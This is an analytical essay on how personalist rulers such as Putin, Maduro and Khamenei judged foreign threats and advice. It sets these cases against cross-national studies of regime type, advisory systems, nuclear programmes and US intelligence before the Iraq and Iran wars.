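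The evidence on these cases consists of leaks, anonymous interviews and statements by intelligence officials. It appeared within days or months, whereas historians waited decades for the Soviet files. But most of its sources had something to gain. Officials on the losing side want to be seen as having given warning, and the winners want their enemy to look arrogant. The number of witnesses is also hard to determine. Much of what outsiders know about Maduro's last weeks comes from a few New York Times and Reuters stories that newspapers from Malaysia to Puerto Rico reprinted, so ten articles may rest on the same handful of people. Accounts published before the outcome deserve more trust, because the sources couldn't yet adjust their memories to fit it.

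### What Putin expected in Ukraine

In early November 2021 President Joe Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow. Burns told Putin by telephone that the Americans knew he was preparing to invade Ukraine, and warned him of severe economic penalties, so Putin heard the threat directly from the American government. Burns didn't threaten war, and in December Biden publicly ruled out sending American troops to fight Russia in Ukraine. Burns later said that he found Putin unmoved and convinced that his chance to dominate Ukraine was slipping away, which would have made waiting look risky.

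CIA director William Burns told Congress in March 2022 that Putin had assumed that Ukraine was weak, that European governments were distracted, that Russia's currency reserves would protect it from sanctions, and that its modernized army would win quickly and easily. All four assumptions proved wrong. In the case of the reserves, at least, Western threats of sanctions had been too vague for Putin to realize his mistake. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the reserves, and Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, admitted that nobody forecasting the sanctions had imagined they would do so.

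Journalists soon blamed the Federal Security Service, or FSB, the main successor to the KGB. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) summarizes an investigation by the Russian outlet iStories, which found that Putin relied on the FSB's "fifth department", led by Sergey Beseda, for information on the former Soviet countries. Its officers had a reputation for incompetence and for "selling air" when they lacked reliable facts. In the version that 1619 Education carries, one of the investigation's sources called Putin the most uninformed person who could have made the decision. The same article mentions other security officers who were hostile to the department, so some of the people describing its failures may have been its rivals.

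Bad reporting may also have causes other than fear and flattery. *No War for Old Spies*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds Russian intelligence failures at every level of command and attributes them to outdated Soviet attitudes. Officers who sincerely thought of Ukraine as a Soviet province would have misjudged it even under a ruler who welcomed bad news. Their domestic work may also have left Russia's intelligence services poorly suited to studying a foreign society. *Putin's Counterintelligence State* (Hosaka, 2022) describes security agencies that reach into every sector and hunt for hidden traitors, with the armed forces as a primary target. An agency trained to look for foreign agents may easily mistake a neighbouring country's hostility for the work of a few people in that country's capital.

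In July 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, so everybody who reported to him knew what he hoped to hear. By most accounts he planned the invasion with a handful of security officials, and many ministers learned of it only when it began. Three days before the invasion, he had the members of his Security Council speak one by one on television about recognizing two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer, and Putin sharply told him to speak plainly. The meeting was partly staged and can't show how these men talked in private, but Putin gave no sign of wanting anyone to disagree with him.

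People who had no reason to fear Putin made some of the same mistakes, which makes it harder to blame his advisers. American intelligence agencies predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall within days. General Scott Berrier, who ran the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told senators that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong. French intelligence judged the war better but failed to predict the invasion. According to Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, it thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia would therefore choose another option. Better advisers might have told Putin how difficult the French thought the war would be, but that was a minority view even among his adversaries.

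At the end of March 2022 the White House said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about the army's performance and the effect of sanctions because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. The head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, said much the same a day later. These statements describe what Putin was being told five weeks into the war, and don't show what anybody told him before it. Neither government published its evidence, and both had a reason to make the claim whether or not it was true, since it might make Putin distrust his generals.

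If advisers did mislead Putin, the usual models suggest that he should have punished them once he found out. Accounts differ on whether he did. Andrei Soldatov, a Russian journalist who covers the security services, reported that Beseda was under house arrest within weeks of the invasion. US officials later said they had seen no sign that Putin had held anyone to account. When RFE/RL asked Soldatov about this, he said the Kremlin was promoting that story because officially everything was going according to plan. If Beseda did lose Putin's favour, he had regained it by March 2025, when Putin sent him to Saudi Arabia to negotiate with the Americans. Officials have little reason to be more careful if they can keep their careers after misjudging a war this badly.

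### What Putin has avoided

Putin overestimated what he would gain by invading Ukraine and underestimated what he would lose, but it is less clear that he misjudged the risk of ruin. He expected NATO not to fight for Ukraine, and it didn't. He faced real danger at home in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow, but they turned back and Putin is still in power. A ruler can be badly wrong about a neighbour's army and still be roughly right about whether a war will destroy him, and only that second judgement affects whether threats of ruin deter him.

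Putin has so far avoided open war with NATO, although its members have given Ukraine weapons that killed large numbers of Russian soldiers. Russia has attacked those weapons inside Ukraine, but not the depots and airfields in Poland that they pass through. Smaller provocations have occurred, as when about twenty drones flew into Poland in September 2025. Moscow said afterward that it had no plans to hit targets there. Putin has also not used a nuclear weapon, even when Ukraine recaptured territory he had just declared part of Russia, or later occupied part of the Kursk region.

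Those who credit deterrence point to the autumn of 2022, when the Russian army was retreating and Putin said that his nuclear threats weren't a bluff. The American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, publicly warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used nuclear weapons, and Burns repeated the warning to Naryshkin in Ankara in November. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon.

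Sceptics reply that Putin may never have wanted to use a nuclear weapon. Ukraine's troops were too spread out for a small one to destroy many of them. China and India, whose trade kept the Russian economy going, objected publicly. He could also mobilize more men and keep fighting, which is what he did. On this view he had so little to gain that even a weak threat would have deterred him. The question is hard to settle from outside because it depends on what Putin would have done without the American warnings. McDermott's worry that he might use a nuclear weapon if cornered also remains untested, since he has never come close to losing everything.

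Putin judged NATO better than he judged Kyiv, which is evidence against the pessimistic argument that his information was uniformly bad. One reason for the difference may be that American military power is easy to see, while Ukrainian resistance was a matter of opinion until the war started. Beseda's department covered Ukraine, and other agencies do most of the spying on NATO. It was also easier for officers to tell Putin that NATO was dangerous, because he said so in his own speeches, than to tell him that Ukrainians would fight, which contradicted his theory of history.

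### Maduro and the American ultimatum

The American campaign against Maduro was compellence, since Washington wanted him to give up power. In August 2025 it raised the reward for his arrest to $50 million. Warships gathered off the coast, and from September American forces sank boats that they said were carrying drugs. On 21 November Donald Trump and Maduro spoke by telephone for less than fifteen minutes. The Star's *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader* (2025) carries Reuters' account of the call, which is based on four people briefed about it. Trump gave Maduro a week to leave the country with his family. That offer of safe passage expired the following Friday, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump reportedly rejects Maduro requests to strong-arm Venezuela*, and the next day Trump declared Venezuelan airspace closed. In late December Maduro rejected another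 ultimatum, which offered him exile in Turkey, according to TheWrap's *Maduro’s ‘Regular Public Dancing’ Was a Factor in Trump’s Decision to Strike*.

Maduro's beliefs during these weeks are harder to establish. Fortune (2026) noted that he had spent months publicly talking up the possibility of an American attack. In private, according to The New York Times' *The Fall of a Strongman*, he repeatedly told people close to him that the Trump administration would not dare attack Caracas. In late December he said he still had time to negotiate a deal to stay, or to leave when he chose. In the version of the article that The Star ran as *The mistake that cost Maduro everything* (2026), some of his associates blamed hubris.

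These accounts appeared after Maduro's capture, but an earlier one supports them. For *Rotating beds and cellphones, Maduro plans to outlast Trump*, Kurmanaev (2025) interviewed seven people close to the government a month before the raid. They said Maduro believed he was in control and could outlast the threat, but that he kept changing phones and sleeping places to protect himself from a precision strike or special forces raid, and had taken on more Cuban bodyguards. So he thought an attack was possible, but seems to have considered it unlikely enough to accept the risk.

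Maduro may also have sounded more confident than he was. A ruler who fears betrayal has to persuade his followers that he will survive, or they will desert him. His behaviour is better evidence of what he believed than his words, though it too was partly a performance. On 31 December he drove a sympathetic journalist around Caracas for an hour with no visible guards. In *With Nicolás Maduro on the Eve of His Kidnapping* (Ramonet 2026), he is calm and offers the Americans talks on drugs and oil. TheWrap cites two people who said that his dancing at public events convinced officials in Washington that he was mocking them. If they are right, a display of calm meant for Venezuelans helped to provoke the attack.

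### Who told Maduro he was safe

The most detailed account of the advice Maduro received comes from a leaked intelligence report. *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (Barraez, 2026) uses it to describe a meeting on 28 December 2025. The defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, warned of a possible American attack and proposed cancelling the soldiers' Christmas leave. Maduro was surprised and rejected the warning. He said lobbyists who carried messages between his government and American officials had guaranteed there would be no military action against the state, himself or his family. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, and Jorge Rodríguez, the head of the National Assembly, supported him, arguing that cancelling leave would alarm the armed forces and might encourage a revolt.

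Trump said after the raid that bad weather had stopped it from going ahead four days earlier, on 30 December. If the leaked report is accurate, Padrino gave his warning two days before that first planned date. The episode resembles Stalin's rejection of Fitin's warning in June 1941. Cabello and Rodríguez's argument also resembles Saddam's reasoning in 2003, when he kept his bridges intact because he feared an uprising more than an invasion.

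There are good reasons to doubt the report. Nobody has said who wrote it or why it leaked eight months after the raid. It flatters the military, whose whole high command lost their posts after 3 January, and embarrasses two politicians. Rodríguez's sister Delcy became acting president two days after Maduro's capture, and Washington chose to work with her. An aide who foresees such an outcome has a motive to mislead his ruler, which makes the report's account of the meeting easier to believe. But a rival who wanted to suggest treachery would have invented the same kind of scene, and nothing in the report shows that Rodríguez or Cabello expected an attack.

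Others blame Cuba, which had supplied Venezuelan presidents with bodyguards and intelligence officers since 2002. In a Miami Herald article carried by Stars and Stripes (2026), a former Cuban agent living in Miami said that Cuba had persuaded Maduro it could guarantee his safety. A retired American counterintelligence officer thought that the Cubans had failed to see how unpredictable Trump was. After six decades of empty threats against their own government, they may have assumed that Trump's threats were empty too. Small Wars Journal's *Venezuela* (2026) cites a former Venezuelan army officer who said that Cuban advisers had convinced Maduro the Americans would not act on their threats.

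None of these witnesses was present, and the exiles' accounts may be biased by their opposition to the Cuban government. Still, if the Cubans did give this advice, they probably believed it, since thirty-two of them died in the raid. Maduro's own circle did not seem to be hiding what it knew either, because some of its members thought a coup had begun when the first explosions hit the Fuerte Tiuna military base.

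Washington also had a source with a stake in the outcome. Oman Observer's *Why Trump refused to back Venezuela's Machado* reports that US officials had become frustrated with María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, because they thought she wrongly described Maduro as close to collapse. They could check her claims against a CIA analysis. Maduro could likewise check his lobbyists' promise against his defence minister's warning, but he had a low opinion of the minister's abilities.

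### Whether defiance was a reasonable gamble

American officials sent Maduro contradictory signals. On 31 October Trump told a reporter that he was not considering strikes inside Venezuela. In an interview the same day, he doubted that there would be a war and then agreed that Maduro's days as president were numbered, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump cagey about looming Venezuela strikes, but says Maduro’s days are numbered*. Officials told Congress that their legal justification for attacking boats did not cover targets on land, according to Latin Times. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told an interviewer that strikes on land would need Congress's approval, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Own Chief of Staff Said President Needed Congress to Approve Land*, but Trump never asked for it.

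Informed Americans were unsure too. On 20 November Elliott Abrams, who had been Trump's envoy for Venezuela, wrote in *How to Topple Maduro* (Abrams 2025) that the administration's position lacked clarity and that it wasn't taking the military action needed to bring Maduro down. Maduro had also survived Trump's first attempt to remove him, in 2019, along with mass protests, several plots and a 70 percent fall in income per head. By the end of December, though, the Americans had seized two tankers, announced a blockade and struck a dock on Venezuelan soil, so someone relying on public evidence should have been more worried than in November.

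Maduro also had strong reasons not to resign. On the November call he offered to step down in return for a full amnesty for himself and his family, an end to the case against him at the International Criminal Court, and the lifting of sanctions on more than a hundred officials. StratNews Global reports that Trump refused most of these terms. Maduro would have gone into exile with a reward offered for his capture, dependent on a host government that might later hand him over. He would also have left behind armed colleagues whom he had failed to protect.

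A rule similar to the one for attacking fits Maduro's choice between staying and leaving. Let D be what he loses by leaving, L what he loses if the Americans remove him, and q his estimate of the chance that they will remove him if he stays. He stays if q × L is smaller than D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100 and that D is 60 without an amnesty and 20 with one.

| Chance of removal if he stays | Leaving without an amnesty (D = 60) | Leaving with an amnesty (D = 20) |
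| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Stays | Leaves |
| 50% | Stays | Leaves |
| 70% | Leaves | Leaves |

If Maduro thought the chance was 30 percent when the evidence supported 50, he was misinformed, but correcting him would not have changed his decision. An amnesty would have changed it at either estimate. His mistake matters only if the evidence supported a figure above 60 percent, as it may have by the last week of December. The same calculation suggests why Trump's refusal weakened the threat, since a threat with no safe way out works only on a ruler who is nearly sure it is real.

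Maduro's more serious mistake was probably misjudging how much time he had. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* reports that he was willing to negotiate but not to leave. In the spring of 2025 his envoys had discussed a recall vote in 2027 and a slow handover to his vice president, so he had some experience of deadlines slipping. Waiting also seemed to carry little risk, since he could always accept exile later. Meanwhile, a small CIA team had been tracking his movements since August, and American special forces were rehearsing on a replica of his house.

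### Did Khamenei see the strike coming?

Iran, like Venezuela, faced a demand backed by a threat. After the regime killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, Trump came close to ordering strikes, then pulled back and started a large military build-up. American negotiators wanted Iran to give up uranium enrichment, limit its missiles and stop funding armed groups abroad. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* quotes a US official as saying the Iranians were told explicitly that strikes would follow without quick progress on a deal. The attack came on the morning of Saturday 28 February, two days after the last talks in Geneva.

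According to Axios, Khamenei "never saw it coming". He was above ground in his compound for a routine Saturday meeting, which the Americans and Israelis had chosen a week earlier as their opportunity. An Israeli intelligence official said the Iranians were arrogant and thought Trump would not act. Axios warns that its account rests largely on American and allied officials, who wanted the operation to look brilliant and the negotiations to look sincere.

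Four Iranian officials gave the New York Times a different account. According to a summary by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, they said Khamenei had told a close circle that if war came, he would rather stay at his compound and become a martyr than have history judge him a leader who hid. These officials also had a motive to tell it this way, because a leader who chose to die is more inspiring than one whose enemies tricked him. The sources also disagree about where he was. Axios places him in a meeting with his top advisers. In the Iranian version, he was in his office waiting for a briefing while the Supreme National Security Council met elsewhere in the compound.

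Both accounts can be true, since Khamenei may have accepted the risk of dying in a war without expecting it to start that morning. His colleagues' behaviour suggests that the attack was a surprise. Hvylya reports that nobody expected an attack in daylight and that the council saw no reason to move to a bunker. Even if Khamenei wanted martyrdom, he would hardly have wanted his senior officials to die with him. The attackers worried that he would go to his bunker if he suspected anything, so they evidently didn't think he had decided to stay above ground whatever happened. He had reportedly taken shelter during the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025.

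Khamenei's reasons for discounting the threat are open to interpretation. In The Jerusalem Post, Aviram Bellaishe, a former Israeli security official, argues that Khamenei judged Trump by his past behavior. Trump had called off a strike in 2019 with aircraft already airborne. In February 2026 he set a deadline of ten to fifteen days, which passed on the 26th while talks continued. In Bellaishe's account, Khamenei concluded that Trump wanted a deal more than a fight. This explanation does not depend on advisers telling Khamenei what he wanted to hear. Bellaishe says they warned him in January that the regime might collapse from within, which suggests that they did give him bad news.

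Political scientists don't usually class Iran as personalist. The clergy, elected officials and the Revolutionary Guards all hold some power, and an assembly of clerics chooses the supreme leader and can in theory dismiss him. Bellaishe describes something closer to one-man rule, in which Khamenei spent decades ensuring that nobody could make an important decision without him. But he also thinks that any real nuclear concession needed the consent of bodies that Khamenei had designed to resist concessions. If so, Khamenei might not have reached a deal in time even with perfect information about Trump's intentions. Either way, the case is poor evidence about personalist rulers.

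### Martyrdom as a preference

If the Iranian officials are right, Khamenei was willing to die, and an adviser could not have changed that by correcting his facts. Unlike misinformation, which distorts what a ruler expects to happen, a wish for martyrdom reduces how much he minds the outcome, which lowers L in the decision rule. If the ruler in the earlier example puts the loss from ruin at 30 units instead of 100, the added expected loss falls from 25 to 7.5. That is less than the gain of 10, so he attacks even though everything he believes is true.

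Clearer warnings help deter a ruler who has bad information, but to deter one who accepts death, an opponent has to threaten something else he values. Khamenei plainly valued some things more than his life, including the survival of the Islamic Republic, and he was cautious for most of his rule. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and the war ended a day later. Bellaishe judges that Khamenei didn't seek death but would have accepted it, and preferred it to surrender. If so, it would have been very hard to force him to give up enrichment, but it doesn't follow that he would have welcomed a war that destroyed his state.

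### Threats and surprise attacks

The attack on Iran also shows that false beliefs can come from the enemy. Trump's negotiators, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, suspected before they reached Geneva that no deal was possible. They went anyway, which kept the Iranians believing that diplomacy could still succeed. Compellence requires the target to believe that an attack is coming, but a raid on his compound works best if he doesn't. By the last week of February, the attackers needed Khamenei to misjudge them. Some of the American statements that reassured Maduro may have served a similar purpose, although confusion in Washington would explain them equally well. Even an honest and competent adviser could have been wrong in both cases.

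A government that threatens to retaliate has less reason to mislead. It can hide when and how it would respond while making it as clear as possible that it would respond. Rulers' failures to foresee these two attacks are therefore only a rough guide to how well they would understand a warning of retaliation for an attack of their own.

The attacks may change what other rulers expect. Both came while the target was still offering to talk. A ruler who concludes that the Americans may kill or capture him even if he negotiates will see more danger in holding back, which weakens deterrence. But he may also take American threats more seriously, which strengthens it. Delcy Rodríguez seems to have taken them more seriously. Small Wars Journal recounts that the day after the raid, Trump threatened her with a fate probably worse than Maduro's, and that hours later she told the secretary of state, Marco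 Rubio, "We'll do whatever you need". Khamenei had eight weeks to consider the same example and still refused to give up enrichment.

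## Statistical comparisons of regimes, and whether democracies err less

Saddam, Stalin and Maduro attract attention partly because their mistakes had such serious consequences, so their cases can't show how common such mistakes are. To try to find out, political scientists classify the world's governments year by year and compare how often each kind starts conflicts, meets resistance to its threats or tries to build nuclear weapons. Personalist regimes stand out in these comparisons, but it is much less clear why, because very few researchers have been able to measure what rulers knew.

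### Which autocracies start conflicts

Much of the recent debate starts from a 2012 study by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, which covers the years from 1946 to 1999. She sorted autocracies by whether senior officials could remove the leader and whether those officials were civilians or soldiers. In what she called a machine, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, civilians could hold the leader to account, while in a junta, officers could. A boss, such as Saddam, ruled alone with civilian backing, and a strongman ruled alone with the army behind him.

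Weeks then compared how often each type started a militarized dispute, meaning that it threatened or used force against another state. Juntas, bosses and strongmen all did so more often than machines, which were no more belligerent overall than democracies. So a dictatorship in which civilian colleagues can sack the leader may be no more aggressive than an elected government.

Her explanation doesn't require anyone to be misinformed. Nobody can restrain or remove a belligerent personalist ruler, and the men who win such posts tend to be comfortable using force. Officers in a junta can remove their leader, but they are less sceptical of force than civilians are.

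Other researchers disagree about which feature of a regime matters. Brian Lai and Dan Slater argued in 2006 that military rule made a regime more aggressive, and that it mattered little whether one man or a group was in charge. Later work suggests that territorial threats may explain the link with military rule. Military rule is more likely to emerge and last where a neighbour threatens a country's territory, and such threats give any government more to fight about. Once researchers account for territorial rivalries, military dictatorships no longer appear more aggressive than party dictatorships, whether they are led by one general or a junta. This explanation is a weaker objection to the result for civilian bosses, because territorial threats don't seem to make other kinds of autocracy more common.

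### Threats sent and threats received

Weeks's earlier article, from 2008, examined how other countries respond to a dictator's threats in light of audience costs, the punishment a leader would suffer at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Threats are more believable from a leader who risks that punishment. A politburo can punish a leader, as Khrushchev found in 1964, although many scholars had thought audience costs gave democracies an advantage. A personalist ruler who controls the secret police and all senior appointments has little to fear from his colleagues, and foreigners can see that.

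She examined whether targets responded with military action in disputes from 1946 to 1999. If targets believe a threat, they should resist it less often. Her estimates control for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Government that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target resisted |
| --- | --- |
| Established democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
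| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Weeks's result held when she left out Iraq, North Korea, the Soviet Union and others, so it did not depend on a few countries. The data are a bigger problem. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out in 2012 that many of the disputes contain no explicit threat, and that a target that does nothing has not necessarily given in. When they looked at explicit demands backed by force, they found no advantage for democracies. Dictators were not their main concern, but the same weakness affects Weeks's figures on dictators.

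These figures also measure the threats rulers make, while deterrence depends on how well a dictator understands the threats he receives. They are only indirect evidence of that understanding. A ruler who keeps making threats when nearly half of them meet resistance may be misjudging his opponents, but he may also want a fight or not mind being defied.

Frantz and Ezrow tried to test understanding more directly by examining how likely different kinds of dictator were to misread their adversaries' signals during disputes and make foreign policy errors. They report that regime type was consistently related to the outcomes they studied, in line with their argument that personalist rulers get worse intelligence. But a ruler's actions in a dispute don't establish whether he misread a signal, because he may understand a credible threat and still prefer to fight.

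Frantz and Ezrow's argument about other regimes also fits poorly with Weeks's estimates. They expected threats from military dictators to be the most credible, because officers can overthrow their leader most easily. In Weeks's data, military regimes met more resistance than single-party ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Frantz and Ezrow warn that institutions in dictatorships keep changing, which makes them hard to classify. They think this mostly hides real differences, so the true effects could be larger than measured.

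### Why different rulers can have the same record

Personalist rulers may start more conflicts because they are misinformed, because violent men rise to such positions, or because they rarely lose office after a defeat. A simplified example shows why we can't tell these explanations apart by counting wars. Suppose four rulers are each considering a war that they have a 40 percent chance of winning.

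| Ruler | Chance of winning he believes in | Value of victory | Cost of defeat | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed and cautious | 40% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 | Refrains |
| Misinformed | 60% | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | Attacks |
| Fond of war | 40% | 200 | 100 | 80 | 60 | Attacks |
| Safe from punishment | 40% | 100 | 50 | 40 | 30 | Attacks |

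The last three start the same wars and lose 60 percent of them. In a 2014 book, Weeks found that personalist rulers are less likely to win the wars they start and can survive defeats that would remove other leaders. Saddam, for example, kept power after losing the Gulf War in 1991. The high rate of defeat may reflect bad information, but it may also reflect rulers who accept poor odds because they love war or have little to lose.

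A large enough threat would still deter all three belligerent rulers. If an opponent could raise the cost of defeat to 400 for each of them, the misinformed ruler would expect a loss of 160 and the other two a loss of 240. None would attack, even though the misinformed ruler would still be wrong about his army.

To separate the explanations, researchers need to know what rulers believed, or at least how information reached them. Weeks's 2012 categories help distinguish the outlook of soldiers from the effect of accountability, but they don't cover intelligence reports. Newer measures of how far power is concentrated in one man, of the kind that Kuehn, Llanos and Richter prefer to fixed categories, could help a little more. If the same ruler starts more disputes after he has removed his rivals, an inborn taste for violence is a poor explanation. But purges tend to leave a ruler both worse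 informed and harder to punish, so either change might still explain the disputes.

### How leaders organize their advisers

The political scientist Tyler Jost has come closest to measuring the flow of information. For his book *Bureaucracies at War*, which Mastro (2025) reviews in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost recorded how leaders in 152 countries organized their national security advisers between 1946 and 2015. In an integrated system, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise the leader together and can check one another's claims. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader separately. In a fragmented system, the leader excludes most officials from decisions, so they have little reason to gather information for him.

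By Jost's count, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the crises they have started since the Second World War. He found that governments with integrated systems were more likely to achieve their goals in international crises, and that advisory design predicts decision-making in crises better than regime type does. Mastro regards the second finding as the biggest contribution of Jost's statistical work.

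His case studies include bad decisions by both kinds of government. Before the 1962 war with China, India's elected prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, sidelined his defence advisers, who had feared that India couldn't hold its new outposts on the disputed border. Lyndon Johnson moved decisions on Vietnam from the National Security Council to informal Tuesday lunches. He escalated the war even though officials had run several war games in which bombing failed to stop North Vietnam's support for the insurgency in the South.

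Mao Zedong's handling of two crises provides a useful comparison because the leader was the same in both. He let officials debate during a crisis over Taiwan in 1962. During the Cultural Revolution he cut himself off from them, and in 1969 he had Soviet troops ambushed on the border, expecting this to make Moscow ease the pressure on China. Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was as serious as he thought. A violent temperament can't easily explain the change, though by 1969 Mao was older and had just thrown his own government into chaos.

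Leaders choose their own advisory systems, and better data won't remove the weakness this creates in Jost's statistics. Jost argues that leaders avoid integrated systems when they think officials are able and willing to harm them politically. This closely resembles Egorov and Sonin's trade-off between loyalty and competence, extended to elected leaders. But a politically insecure leader may also take more risks abroad for reasons unrelated to his information. Allies of the United States are also more likely to have integrated systems, and American support may be why some of them do well in crises.

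Mastro's main criticism is that Jost treats the information inside a bureaucracy as clearer than it is. Officials are often uncertain themselves, and even in an integrated system, a leader who receives an accurate report may dismiss it because it conflicts with what he believes. She cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give great weight to personal impressions of their opponents, while intelligence agencies concentrate on things like military capabilities.

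### Why deterrence looks worse than it is

Achen and Snidal point out that successful threats leave no crisis to study. As an invented example, suppose rulers consider attacking on 200 occasions when they face a clear threat. They attack on 10 and decide against it on the other 190. Outsiders notice only 10 of those 190 decisions, because in those cases the ruler had already moved troops. Archives open mostly when regimes fall, and regimes fall more often after losing a war, so suppose historians eventually get the files on four of the attacks but only one of the visible retreats.

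| Evidence | Attacks | Restraint | Apparent failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every occasion | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Crises that outsiders noticed | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Cases with open archives | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Someone who read only the archives would conclude that threats usually fail, even though they failed one time in twenty. This is a reason to be cautious about Iraq, whose records became available because foreign troops captured them.

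The opposite error is to credit threats for a ruler's restraint when he had no real wish to attack. If that was true on 150 of the 200 occasions, deterrence failed in 10 of the remaining 50, or 20 percent. People make this mistake when they count every year in the decades without a nuclear attack as a success for deterrence.

Selection bias affects the cross-national studies to different degrees. Weeks's 2012 comparison includes peaceful years, but it can't distinguish rulers who were deterred from rulers who had no interest in conflict. Her 2008 article and Jost's analysis begin only after a dispute or crisis exists, so they miss threats that worked immediately. A comparison between regimes can still be valid if the missing cases are equally common in every type of regime, but they may not be. If personalist rulers are bad at recognizing danger early, more of their retreats will happen in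 public, and they will look different from party leaders who quietly dropped the same plans.

### Wanting a nuclear weapon and building one

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that researchers saw little link between regime type and the pursuit of nuclear weapons because they grouped all autocracies together, which hid the behaviour of personalist dictators. Way and Weeks's 2012 draft gives raw figures for 1946 to 2009, using two lists of nuclear programmes. On one list, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4 percent of their years in power, against about 2.7 percent for all other governments. On the other, the figures are 7 and 2.1 percent. The lists disagree about several countries, including Egypt and Libya, so finding the pattern in both makes it more credible.

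Way and Weeks leave some factors that other studies include, such as alliances and past conflicts, out of their main statistical models. They reason that a personalist ruler's own conduct partly determines these factors, so adjusting for them would distort the estimate of his regime's total effect. They compare this to estimating education's effect on earnings while holding occupation constant, which excludes one of the main ways education raises earnings. Their conclusion didn't change when they added these factors as a check.

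A desire for nuclear weapons is not evidence that a dictator is misinformed, because one who wants a bomb to avoid being overthrown understands deterrence quite well. Way and Weeks argue that personalist rulers weaken their armies to prevent coups and then need another defence against foreign powers. A bomb suits them because it is built by scientists, who are less likely than generals to seize power. Such a ruler also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or to international isolation. Way and Weeks mention narcissism as a further motive.

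Building the weapon is harder for many of these regimes. Jacques Hymans calculated in 2012 that successful programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen. He blamed rulers of states with weak institutions, who ruin the projects by interfering with their scientists. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, introduces Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's comparison of Iraq and Libya. Iraq made considerable progress before the 1991 war. Muammar Gaddafi had severely weakened Libya's state institutions, and when he gave up his programme in 2003, much of the equipment he had bought abroad was still in crates.

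But personal rule didn't prevent Stalin, Mao or the Kims from getting the bomb. Way and Weeks distinguish personalist regimes from those without a proper bureaucracy, and give Stalin's Soviet Union as an example of a single ruler with a capable state beneath him. The obstacle to getting the bomb is a weak state. Where a ruler has wrecked his institutions, frightened officials who mislead him about a war will probably also mislead him about the progress of a weapon, so his bad information makes him less able to do harm as well as more likely to misjudge a war.

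Among countries that could build a nuclear weapon but have not, those with personalist rulers start more international conflicts than democracies or other autocracies. McDermott (2026) argues that human biases, rapid innovation and the spread of personalist regimes threaten deterrence more in combination than any of them would alone. The finding about conflicts fits her view that personal rule and dangerous technology are a bad combination. It does not test the role of biases, since a well-informed ruler might also become bolder when he is close to having a bomb.

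### American intelligence before the invasion of Iraq

When the United States decided to invade Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush believed false information and didn't follow good advice, even though American officials could disagree with him without risking their lives. This is hard to reconcile with the view that frightened advisers are the main cause of disastrous wars, because democracies should then be much better at avoiding them.

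In October 2002 US intelligence agencies wrongly stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. State Department analysts disputed the claim that Iraq was also rebuilding its nuclear programme, but there was little disagreement about the other weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but said that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. This was a mild form of Prendergast's yes-man problem, and it arose even though nobody feared prison for dissenting.

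The agencies were much better at predicting what would follow an invasion. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for all the agencies, warned that building a democracy in Iraq would be long, difficult and probably turbulent, and that rival groups might fight one another. A month later General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, publicly dismissed such estimates as wildly off the mark. The United States invaded with a smaller force, and an insurgency followed, then a civil war.

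Paul Pillar, who oversaw the January assessments, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. Bush and his colleagues say that the reports on weapons were wrong, that Congress and foreign governments had believed much the same, and that after the attacks of September 2001 leaving Saddam alone seemed too dangerous. Both accounts can be partly right. Mistaken reports made waiting look riskier than it was, but no analyst had told Bush that the occupation would be easy.

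### American warnings before the attack on Iran

In 2026 the most important warnings again seem to have been about consequences. In the week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, American newspapers reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned Donald Trump of the risks of a major campaign, including casualties and munitions shortages. Trump replied publicly that Caine did not oppose a war and thought the United States would win it easily. These reports are more believable than later ones because they appeared before anyone knew how the war would go.

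In March the Washington Post reported that the National Intelligence Council had judged, shortly before the attack, that even a large American assault was unlikely to bring down the Iranian government. Iran's clerics chose a new supreme leader within about ten days of Khamenei's death. Trump said nobody had expected Iran to strike its Gulf neighbours in response. Reuters then cited sources who said his briefings had included that possibility.

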